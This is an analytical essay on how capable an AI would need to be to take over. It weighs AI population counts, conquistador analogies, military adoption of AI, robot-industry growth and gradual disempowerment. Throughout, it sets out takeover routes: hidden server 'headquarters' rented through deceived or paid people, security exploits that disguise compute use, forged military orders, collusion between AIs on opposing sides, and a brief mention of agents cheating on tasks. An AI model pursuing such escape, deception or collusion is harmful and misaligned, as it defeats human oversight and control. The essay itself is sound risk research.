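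The largest recent count, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is a forecast. It uses the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips can be made, to estimate chip production from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use the most capable models. An efficient open model would allow nearly 2 billion.

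| Count | Machines | AIs running at once | Equivalent in full-time workers, by hours or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those behind one enormous training run lasting a year | 320 million | 1.3 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's machines for running models | Not stated | 7 million |
| 01.me | All existing AI computing power in early 2026 | Not stated | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | Chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
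| Li and Bye, efficient open model | The same chips | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

So the world may soon have enough chips to run an AI population within a factor of ten of Karnofsky's, although companies may take longer to build the data centres. But all of Karnofsky's copies ran on the machines of whoever had trained them, while the agents in Li and Bye's count would be different models from competing companies, working for millions of customers. The count is also in hours, and an hour of an agent's work may not equal an hour of a person's. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies.

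The number of AIs matters most in fields where few people work. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers have driven recent progress in AI. A million human-level AIs would far outnumber them, while a million extra people would hardly change world agriculture. Grace adds that the total amount of thinking is what counts. If all the AIs together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably can't take over the world, and if they are as capable as a million present-day civilisations, they probably can. The populations in the table fall between the two, so much depends on how the AIs divide their effort between taking control and doing their customers' work.

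### A few hundred soldiers against an empire

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "only strongly superior to humans on one or two dimensions" might have a decisive advantage. They also say that groups of people have repeatedly come to dominate others through fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Only the second claim supports a threshold near H, because an AI that is strongly superior in one respect could be far above human level in that respect.

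In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a study of three such conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital. He marched to the coast, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. The capital rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. For the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of his army.

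Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him. The Spaniards later ruled through puppet rulers and took about forty years to put down all resistance. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, even though his opponents had more cannons than he did in several battles.

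Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them his equipment and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico. He also credits the conquerors with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. Pizarro could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore succeed without miraculous weapons. It could advise one human faction against another and might be the real ruler by the end of the conflict. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

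Historians put more weight on the conquerors' circumstances. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the divisions within both empires alongside the Spaniards' boldness, firepower and horses. Another Macmillan chapter, *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped in the Americas. But he points out that smallpox came after Cortés had already seized the emperor, that it struck his local allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He suggests that if disease was important, the lesson might be that a moderate advantage plus general chaos lets a tiny group dominate a much larger one.

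That fallback is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because it makes the chaos part of the explanation. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), J. C. Sharman, who teaches international relations at Cambridge, goes further and argues that military innovation contributed little to early European expansion. In his view, Europeans succeeded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. His book on the subject describes European supremacy at sea as gained by default. According to the summary on Hoopla, a digital library service, the land-based states nearby were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea. If so, Afonso's strongest potential opponents had not tried very hard to keep what he was taking.

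*Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of Sharman's book, reports that between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease counted for more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small footholds on the coast. Europeans had broadly similar weapons and experience everywhere, so these can't explain why they won an empire in one place and a trading post in another. The advantage probably still mattered, since the Aztecs' local enemies had not overthrown them before Cortés arrived, but what it achieved depended on the conditions the Europeans found.

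It is also hard to attribute the Spaniards' victory to intelligence, because nobody has shown that they were cleverer than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of experience in conquest. That may be true, but we can't tell from these cases, because no side had that kind of advantage in intelligence.

The cases better support the idea that an attacker can get most of its strength from conflicts between other groups. The city of Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies. An AI might gain strength in the same way by helping rival companies or governments against one another, so T is probably lower in a divided world. Modern states have more warning than the Aztecs, who knew almost nothing about Europeans when Cortés landed. One reader of Kokotajlo's study wondered why such takeovers are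 so rare now, and suggested that international law or a leading power might punish the attempt.

### Lions and chimpanzees

Lions are stronger than people, and chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, but people could wipe out either species. According to many introductions to AI risk, people have this power because of their intelligence, so anything more intelligent would have the same power over us.

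What an intelligent being can do also depends on its circumstances. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for a few hundred thousand years, but for most of that time they could not have wiped out lions. They lacked the knowledge and tools that later generations built up, and the numbers to use them. A modern person without these would still be in trouble among lions. Alexander concedes this in his FAQ when he replies that an AI would have human civilisation to work with.

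Chimpanzees are a better test of intelligence, because they have lived alongside people all this time without building up anything comparable. But it matters which mental difference was responsible. Grace suggests that the small differences between human and ape brains may include some that help with communication. If the great gain came from being able to pass knowledge on, human-level AI would already have that ability, and a little more intelligence might not bring another jump of the same kind. Grace also points out that elephants, for all their intelligence, do not rule over gnats. (That is a weaker example, since elephants have little reason to try.)

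Humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees. So even if intelligence accounts for all of our power over them, the comparison is much better evidence that a superintelligence could take control than that an AI only slightly smarter than people could.

### One clever machine, or a society of them

Grace's broader objection is that people owe their power mainly to culture and cooperation. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more despite being less intelligent because he benefits from earlier people's discoveries and from banks, shops and messaging systems that connect him to millions of others.

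If this is right, an AI twice as clever as any person would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can already buy, not technology twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with von Neumann's help. So she thinks anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons on its own is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

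Grace allows for an exception. Suppose several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 is only slightly better than the best human, yet it has done something no human can. Whether a lone AI could invent a decisive weapon depends on whether weapons research resembles this case or the usual one. The Manhattan Project supports Grace's view, but one example can't prove that every dangerous invention needs so many people.

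Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people get ahead of one another. By the estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

One reply, which Alexander's second scale would suggest, is that people are so similar in intelligence that its effects barely show. Grace answers with chess, where the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is not obviously a small part of the full range of ability. Computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur to world-champion level. But chess is only one skill, income is a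 poor measure of power, and Mensa has never tried to take over anything. This evidence makes it doubtful that one slightly smarter AI would overpower everyone, but it has little bearing on what millions of AIs with a shared aim could do.

Such a population could have its own version of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AIs could copy themselves and trade experiences. Epoch AI similarly argues that if millions of digital workers learned on the job and shared the results, they could build up knowledge much faster than people do. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI modestly above human level, gives the example of a human team, which often has to wait for the one member who understands some part of a project. A team of AIs could copy that member, memories included, and carry on.

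Grace largely accepts this reply. She guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and so at least as likely to outperform us as the usual account implies. But the gains from copying AIs are limited. The Second Thoughts essay predicts that a million Einsteins on one project would run into diminishing returns, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots.

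Grace's remaining doubt is about who benefits from AIs' work. AIs don't normally receive wages or own property, so the proceeds go to their owners. People may also refuse to give them rights or positions of trust. Large corporations already combine the abilities of many thousands of people and pursue goals that differ somewhat from society's, yet society mostly keeps them under control. Grace suggests this may be because corporations consist of people, who can hold them back. A population of AIs might lack that restraint, but only if its members stopped working for their owners and started working for one another.

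### Acting together and keeping the computers running

The argument about numbers therefore depends mainly on assuming that the 320 million copies would act together and keep their computers running, rather than just work for hire.

Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate and says little about how, beyond suggesting that they could email one another. One reader objected that companies will use other AIs to watch the ones they employ, and that any channel that helps AIs trust one another would also help the watchers. For example, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that nobody can take such oversight for granted, and that his post was only about what would happen if the AIs did aim to defeat humanity. That is a fair limit for a single post, but it leaves out a large part of the argument.

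Copies of one model have an advantage over human conspirators, because they might share the same goals and be able to predict one another without communicating. Agents coordinated to cheat on tasks in 2026, which makes this easier to believe. But the copies' similarity also helps the people monitoring them, because whatever those people learn from one copy probably applies to the rest.

A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. If each of 300 million copies had an independent one-in-100-million chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95% (1 − e⁻³). The real figure could be much lower, since copies of one model don't act independently and most wouldn't need to know the plan. People might also ignore a warning. Even so, a larger population has more ways to be found out, which offsets some of the benefit of numbers.

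Karnofsky accepts that once people understood what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. So he thinks the AIs would need at least one safe "headquarters". People the AIs had paid, deceived or threatened could rent servers and buy property for them. The AIs could also exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear busy with ordinary work. If they already operated military drones, they might be able to defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

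Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this either. If human-level AI existed but people ran few copies, plenty of computing power would be available for it to use. Karnofsky describes this, in a phrase borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One escaped AI could break into some servers, recruit a few helpers and earn money to rent more servers. A capable criminal group could plausibly do each of these things, but it is doubtful whether the AI could grow from a few copies to many millions before anyone noticed.

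Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, possibly underground. That looks optimistic, at least for now. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply about 15 AI workers per chip (seven million workers on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s). At that rate, a hidden population of one million would need nearly 70,000 chips, which would draw almost 50 megawatts at 700 watts each, not counting other equipment. These numbers will fall as AI becomes cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

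For now, though, hundreds of millions of AIs can run only in large data centres, which people own. Most of the AIs would have to stay there and do the work they were built for until they could protect the machines. Waiting could also help them, because businesses and armies might come to depend on the same machines. Shutting the machines down would then do serious damage, and people would have to decide whether suspicion of the AIs justified it.

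## How hard would it be to defeat armies and keep an economy running?

An AI that had broken into every computer in the world would still face people who could bomb its data centres. If it got rid of those people, nobody would be left to run the power stations or make new chips. To keep control, an AI would therefore have to overcome armed forces and find someone or something to do the physical work.

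### Three ways past an army

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that writers on AI risk badly underestimate armed forces. He is a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research institute GovAI. He is responding to a scenario in which rogue AI agents gain control of an AI company and of the systems it develops next. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, and the agents then use them to seize hard power. He quotes Ajeya Cotra's version and mentions others by Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety. He treats a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the field.

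In his view, an AI would have to do some combination of the following:

- take over existing weapons, most often (in these stories) drones and other systems that armed forces have already put under AI control
- build its own weapons, in factories that it builds or takes over, or by persuading enough people to make them
- get armed forces to stand down, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to fight

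Most existing weapons are out of an AI's reach. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases in some 80 other countries. It has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate and guard this equipment, and mostly keep it off the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Pilots still fly most of the drones that armed forces call "AI-enabled", and someone has to switch the drones on or load them onto a catapult.

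For an AI to capture such an army, the army would first have to replace much of its equipment with machines that don't exist yet. Steckler doubts this would happen quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He doesn't think any single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks that together they make a military takeover improbable, and that the delay would give the world time to notice the danger.

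The point about offline equipment is strong against hacking but much weaker against orders given to troops. A soldier whose rifle has no internet connection can still obey a general's command to stay in barracks. A helicopter that no AI can disable still needs fuel, spare parts and someone to tell the crew where to go. Armies keep stocks and train for broken communications, so losing the grid and the networks would probably weaken them over months rather than stop them at once. The obstacles also compound only within a single route, where every step must succeed. Steckler's routes are partly alternatives to one another, so failure on one would not necessarily block the others.

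### How slowly do armies change?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published a much longer study of military AI by Steckler in August 2026. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the barriers into technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Because Steckler wrote both works, the study can't independently confirm his argument, but it gives far more evidence, some of which counts against it.

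Several of the cases make the Pentagon look very slow. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years through a programme called Replicator, but by the deadline it had delivered hundreds. For about a decade the Army paired its Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, but units began leaving the Shadows at home when they went to war. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi militants from Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

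Drone automation also has technical limits. A small drone can't carry a powerful computer, and the best object-recognition models that run on portable hardware do about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Ukraine has strong reasons to automate its drones, yet it still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

Other cases in the study show that armies can adopt new technology quickly when they want to. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone it had reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed, and the drone was used in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut the approval time for a new unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Software spreads even more easily. An American intelligence official told a reporter that the military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, reached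 1,000 with computer vision, and reached 5,000 after adding Anthropic's Claude.

Steckler also concedes that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers. Mass-producing autonomous drones would still require substitutes for Chinese parts, which would have to be developed because nobody makes them yet, and units would need time to learn a new way of fighting. But several takeover scenarios, including the race ending of *AI 2027*, involve such a crisis. In these scenarios, fear of an enemy overrides peacetime bureaucracy, so it offers little protection.

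The barriers may also fall without a war. The study advises the Pentagon to lower several of them by accepting more industrial and operational risk, so that the United States keeps its military lead. It also advises keeping careful testing and human authority over the use of force, but in May 2025 the Pentagon had ordered its testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74%.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, agrees that the American problem with military AI comes from institutions rather than technology. This is some independent support for Steckler's view of the present, but institutional obstacles can be removed faster than physical ones.

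Another reason for doubt is that air power failed against Iran even with help from AI, as Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and, by Steckler's account, still had no strategic success. An AI that captured a fleet of bombers might have the same trouble, destroying a great deal without getting a hostile population to do what it wanted.

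### Why armies might hand over control anyway

Competition could lead armed forces to rely on AI despite their reluctance. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Cotra expects that every country's armed forces would eventually depend wholly on AI, because their rivals' forces would too. If the AI systems on both sides were severely misaligned, they might work together to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

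The dependence is easier to believe in than the cooperation. AIs on opposite sides would have to find a way to communicate, agree on a deal and trust each other to keep it, while both armies watched for signs of betrayal. Cotra thinks cooperation is possible because companies are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so the same fault could appear on both sides.

Dependence would be dangerous even without such a bargain. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains that an army would lose a safeguard if machines that obey perfectly replaced the people in its chain of command. An order such as "take and hold this island" passes down through many officers, who turn it into detailed instructions. They nearly always obey, but they can question an order, delay carrying it out, or refuse it because it is plainly illegal.

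To illustrate how much the safeguard might matter, suppose an order to attack the country's own government has to pass through five officers, each with a 30% chance of refusing. The order reaches the troops about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If machines that never refuse replace four of the officers, it gets through 70% of the time, and if they replace all five, it always does. Plans already exist to replace people at the lowest level with "loyal wingman" drones, which fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft.

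Torges thinks the danger rises well before the military is fully automated, because it depends on how few points in the network control a decisive share of the force. That weakens the argument that a large army is good protection, because two million troops with offline equipment would help only if they could defeat whatever part of the force is automated.

Torges also describes defences, many of them modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. An army can authenticate orders cryptographically, limit how much of the force any one system can reach, and avoid giving all its machines the same weakness. Commanders have good reason to want these protections, which preserve their own control, though they have less reason to want a rule that a second person must approve their orders. This supports Steckler's view, since the people in charge would be trying to keep a misaligned AI from capturing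 their army.

Disconnection might protect armies less than it first appears to. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. Poor connections make it harder to take control of a weapon remotely, but they also give armies a reason to put more decision-making inside the weapon, where a fault from training would be present in every copy.

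So far armies have adopted AI much faster in offices than in weapons. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), the Pentagon's internal AI platform reached 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, more than 42% of everyone who works in defence, and they had made 100,000 custom AI agents. This rapid uptake is probably the best evidence that armies aren't too slow to change, although the 11 million documents the platform processed suggest that much of its use was for paperwork.

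Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will use AI agents in logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations over the next few years. An AI that manages spare parts might influence which helicopters fly, even though it can't fire their missiles.

People can also keep formal authority while losing much of their real control. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude helped the US military generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A single team checking them all around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Many teams would have had more time for each, but people who mostly approve the machine's suggestions are a weaker safeguard than people who do the work themselves.

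### Human accomplices

An AI with human help could skip many of these obstacles, and a leader who wants more power would be an especially useful accomplice. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with AI would no longer need their support. Military robots that obey one person could carry out the coup. Someone at an AI company could also give the robots a secret loyalty, so that they passed every security test and changed sides after deployment.

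Much of what Davidson and colleagues argue about people who use AI also applies to an AI with goals of its own. If a robot army obeys one general without question, an AI that can forge or influence the general's orders controls the army. Unlike an honest commander, a would-be dictator also has a motive to dismantle the safeguards that Steckler relies on.

Still, the report by Davidson and colleagues does not directly support a low threshold for takeover. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They also expect armed forces to be cautious with fully autonomous systems, but worry that competition will override that caution.

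A coup would give an AI control of only one country, and the others would still have armies. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI might rule one kind of state as a secret adviser and another through an elected puppet. The post adds that an AI could hardly make these moves everywhere at once, and that any delay between them would let other AIs take other countries. An AI might need only the few countries with nuclear weapons or large industries, but these are also the best defended.

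Ordinary helpers, such as the people who rent servers for the AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, are easier to find. They would be much less useful against an army, but they could keep an AI supplied while it waited.

An AI might not need an accomplice if institutions hand over control in the ordinary course of business. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which discusses talk of AI taking over critical infrastructure, asks readers to start with the present world and "play the video forward" without adding convenient miracles on humanity's behalf. That rule is sensible, but it should also exclude convenient miracles on the AI's behalf. Judging from the world in 2026, AI will probably soon do much of the planning and supply work in large armed forces. Concluding that an army will be unable to fight without AI requires a larger assumption.

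### Why an AI that removed people would need factories

An AI's computers need replacement parts when chips fail and power lines come down, and those parts come from supply chains that millions of people run. If the AI killed those people before it had machines to do their work, it would eventually lose its computers.

People disagree about how long an AI could last without industrial civilisation. Some expect its equipment to stop working within weeks or months. Others think a few chips, solar panels and remote-controlled robots would be enough to start rebuilding. Suppose an AI had a million chips with reliable solar power, and 10% of the chips still working failed each year. About 350,000 would be running after ten years and about 42,000 after thirty. On these assumptions, an AI could survive for decades without people. But in that time it would have to start making new chips, which takes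 a chip factory, the factory's suppliers, and their suppliers.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough note, outlines how an economy might come to run without human labour. At first, AI would direct human workers. It could watch through the camera and microphone of a worker's phone and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could grow about tenfold at this stage, with roughly a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations, and two from people who leave desk jobs for manual ones. Later, robots would replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. In the final stage, very small machines would do the building.

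The early stage matters most for a takeover by AI near the human level, because that stage requires no robots. The AI gets physical work done by telling people what to do, and those people may think they are just doing their jobs.

The robot stage depends on how fast machines can make more machines. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it would double in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI to do the cognitive work.

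Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure using better data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Economies now grow slowly because nobody can manufacture workers, and extra factories would stand empty without them. If machines could do all the work, most of the output could go into building more machines. Binder calculates that production would then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build things.

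If an AI has 100,000 general-purpose robots and needs a billion, the stock has to grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 13 doublings (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or under 7 at two. The rate might also rise, because companies usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

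| How fast the number of robots grows | Time from 100,000 to a billion |
|---|---|
| One doubling every six years, as most recently | 80 years |
| One doubling a year | 13.3 years |
| Two doublings a year | 6.6 years |
| One a year at first, with the rate doubling after every five doublings | 8.3 years |
| One a year at first, with the rate doubling after every three doublings | 5.7 years |
| One a year at first, with the rate doubling after every doubling | 2 years |

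The last row seems implausible because it ends with the number of robots doubling about once an hour. Even the row above it ends with a doubling time of about three weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible, and point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. But robots would also have to build chip factories to keep multiplying.

Early growth would also be slower than the table implies. Binder expects the economy's production to take several years to double once AI can do human work, because the world has few suitable robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Mines would also cause delays, since a new one can take three years to build. This doesn't limit the economy to one doubling every three years, because builders can start many mines at once, but the long construction time ties up more labour.

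An AI that began with 10 million robots instead of 100,000 would need 6.6 doublings instead of 13.3, because every tenfold increase in the starting number saves 3.3 doublings. An AI could therefore save years by waiting while people built robots for their own purposes.

A billion is only a guess at how many robots an AI would need. The AI might need far fewer, because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and an AI with no people to feed could do without most of that. But it would still need nearly every kind of industrial product, so it couldn't run just a small part of today's economy.

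The difference between controlling people and killing them matters most for the economy. Binder argues that a few tasks that machines can't do would not hold up growth for long. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But if an AI had killed those people, losing the 5% of tasks they did could halt the whole economy. An AI that needs people for anything important has a strong reason to keep them alive and working, so killing everyone requires considerably more ability than controlling them.

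Binder's calculation assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. If it is right, human-level AI could run an industrial economy without people, given enough time and robots. Of the arguments about physical power, this one best supports a takeover threshold near H. But it assumes that nobody stops the construction. According to the forum post on robotic infrastructure, an AI-controlled country would be most exposed to outside attack during construction. A programme that lasts six to thirteen years and fills whole regions with factories could not stay secret, so from the start the AI would need either people's permission or a way to deter them.

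### Losing control without a takeover

People may well allow AI to take control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI planned to take it. They think economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. Once AI does most jobs better or more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on using people will lose out to those that don't.

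The effects would then reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies has less reason to care how its citizens are doing. Citizens might ask for laws to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have more and more money to influence laws and public opinion.

Binder makes a similar point about states funded by oil. Their rulers don't depend on taxpayers and can often ignore them, and full automation could put every state in that position. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and ministries. Nobody has seen what happens to a democracy when machines do that work too.

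The gradual route probably requires less ability than a seizure of power. AI would have to be good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles, which takes roughly human-level AI, but it would not have to win a fight. There would also be no secret plan to discover and no single step whose failure would end the process. But the gradual route would probably take longer, because most of the barriers that slow down military AI have counterparts outside the military, and robots would have to spread through a large part of the economy.

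This change would be easier to see than a conspiracy among AIs, because job losses, government budgets and military contracts are largely public. But people might miss the point at which they could no longer reverse it, because no single event would mark that point.

Gradual disempowerment need not be a takeover in the usual sense, because people could lose control without any AI or group of AIs gaining it. The takeover threshold T measures what a takeover attempt would require, and gradual disempowerment can happen without an attempt. But the process would lower T for any AI that later tried to take control.

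A more hopeful view is that AIs would keep trading and following laws descended from ours. People might then keep their legal rights and a good deal of property, even if they became relatively powerless. This is possible, but only if the laws continue to protect people who have little power to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and offer no measurements, so their argument is better at showing how people could lose control than how likely that is.

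Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Steckler most deeply about whether a slow transition would help. He expects it to, because people will become more alert to the risks as it goes on. They expect people to have less and less power to act on what they notice. Both effects seem real, and which is stronger may depend on whether armies and industries keep the means to reverse the transition. Those means take a long time to rebuild. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send Ukraine F-16 fighters, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived fifteen months after the agreement, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

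## Could one AI system get far enough ahead of its rivals?

A slow transition gives people time to react and other AI systems time to catch up with the leader, but a fast one might not. Suppose an AI's ability has to double four times to get from human level to the takeover threshold. If ability doubles once a year, people have four years to prepare, and a company three months ahead of its rivals has an AI about 1.2 times as capable as theirs (the fourth root of 2). If ability doubles once a month, people have four months, and the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI 8 times as capable (2³).

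| Ability doubles every | Time for four doublings | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |

"Ability" here must mean something that can double, such as how much research an AI can do in a day on a fixed set of machines. An AI that does eight times as much research is not necessarily eight times as likely to win a conflict.

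### How fast would AI cross the human range?

Alexander prefers a scale on which an average person is only just below Einstein, so AI would soon get from one to the other. A related argument is that the brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical, so the human range must be a narrow band among all possible levels of intelligence, and AI should cross it very quickly.

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) rejects the inference that an AI close to the least capable humans will soon match the most capable. It gives the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might expect it to match the fastest soon. But the slowest rocket car only has a broken fuel tank, which an afternoon's work would fix,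 while the home-made car might need two centuries of invention. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has nearly all of a genius's design, while an AI that performs equally badly may have a much worse one.

Grace adds that much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations, which keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones. People would then differ in intelligence regardless of how hard it was to design a better brain. A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet nobody expected AI to reach genius soon after passing the level of a dead person.

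This answers the argument from similar brains, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. Alexander's evidence from evolution is a little stronger, because chimpanzee and human brains do differ in design. Still, engineers don't follow evolution's path, so it makes more sense to look at how fast AI has improved. Chess programs took decades to go from amateur to world champion level. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, reports that on reasoning-heavy science questions, the best models did little better than guessing in early 2023 and outscored experts with doctorates two years later.

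AI also enters the human range at different times in different skills. If it takes two years to cross the range in each skill but starts on some skills five years later than on others, crossing it in all of them takes seven years. An AI that lags in one skill it needs for a takeover has not reached T, no matter how fast it improved in the rest.

### When does self-improvement speed up?

Human-level AI could do AI research, and its discoveries could make it better at that research. Bostrom described this feedback as a contest between the effort put into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. Economists and forecasters now often summarize the contest with *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. More efficient software gets more useful work out of the same chips.

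Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of machines, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The same machines can then do twice as much research per month. If *r* is 1, the next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so it also takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next doubling requires only 1.4 times as much research and takes about four months. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling requires four times as much research and takes a year. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

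| *r* | Research for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 4 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 7.5 years | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 2.6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. But the exact value of *r* matters much less over a short distance than over a long one. As *r* goes from 0.8 to 2, the time for four doublings only falls from 2.6 years to 1.3, while the time for ten falls from twelve years to less than two. If T is close to H, an AI might reach T quickly even without an intelligence explosion.

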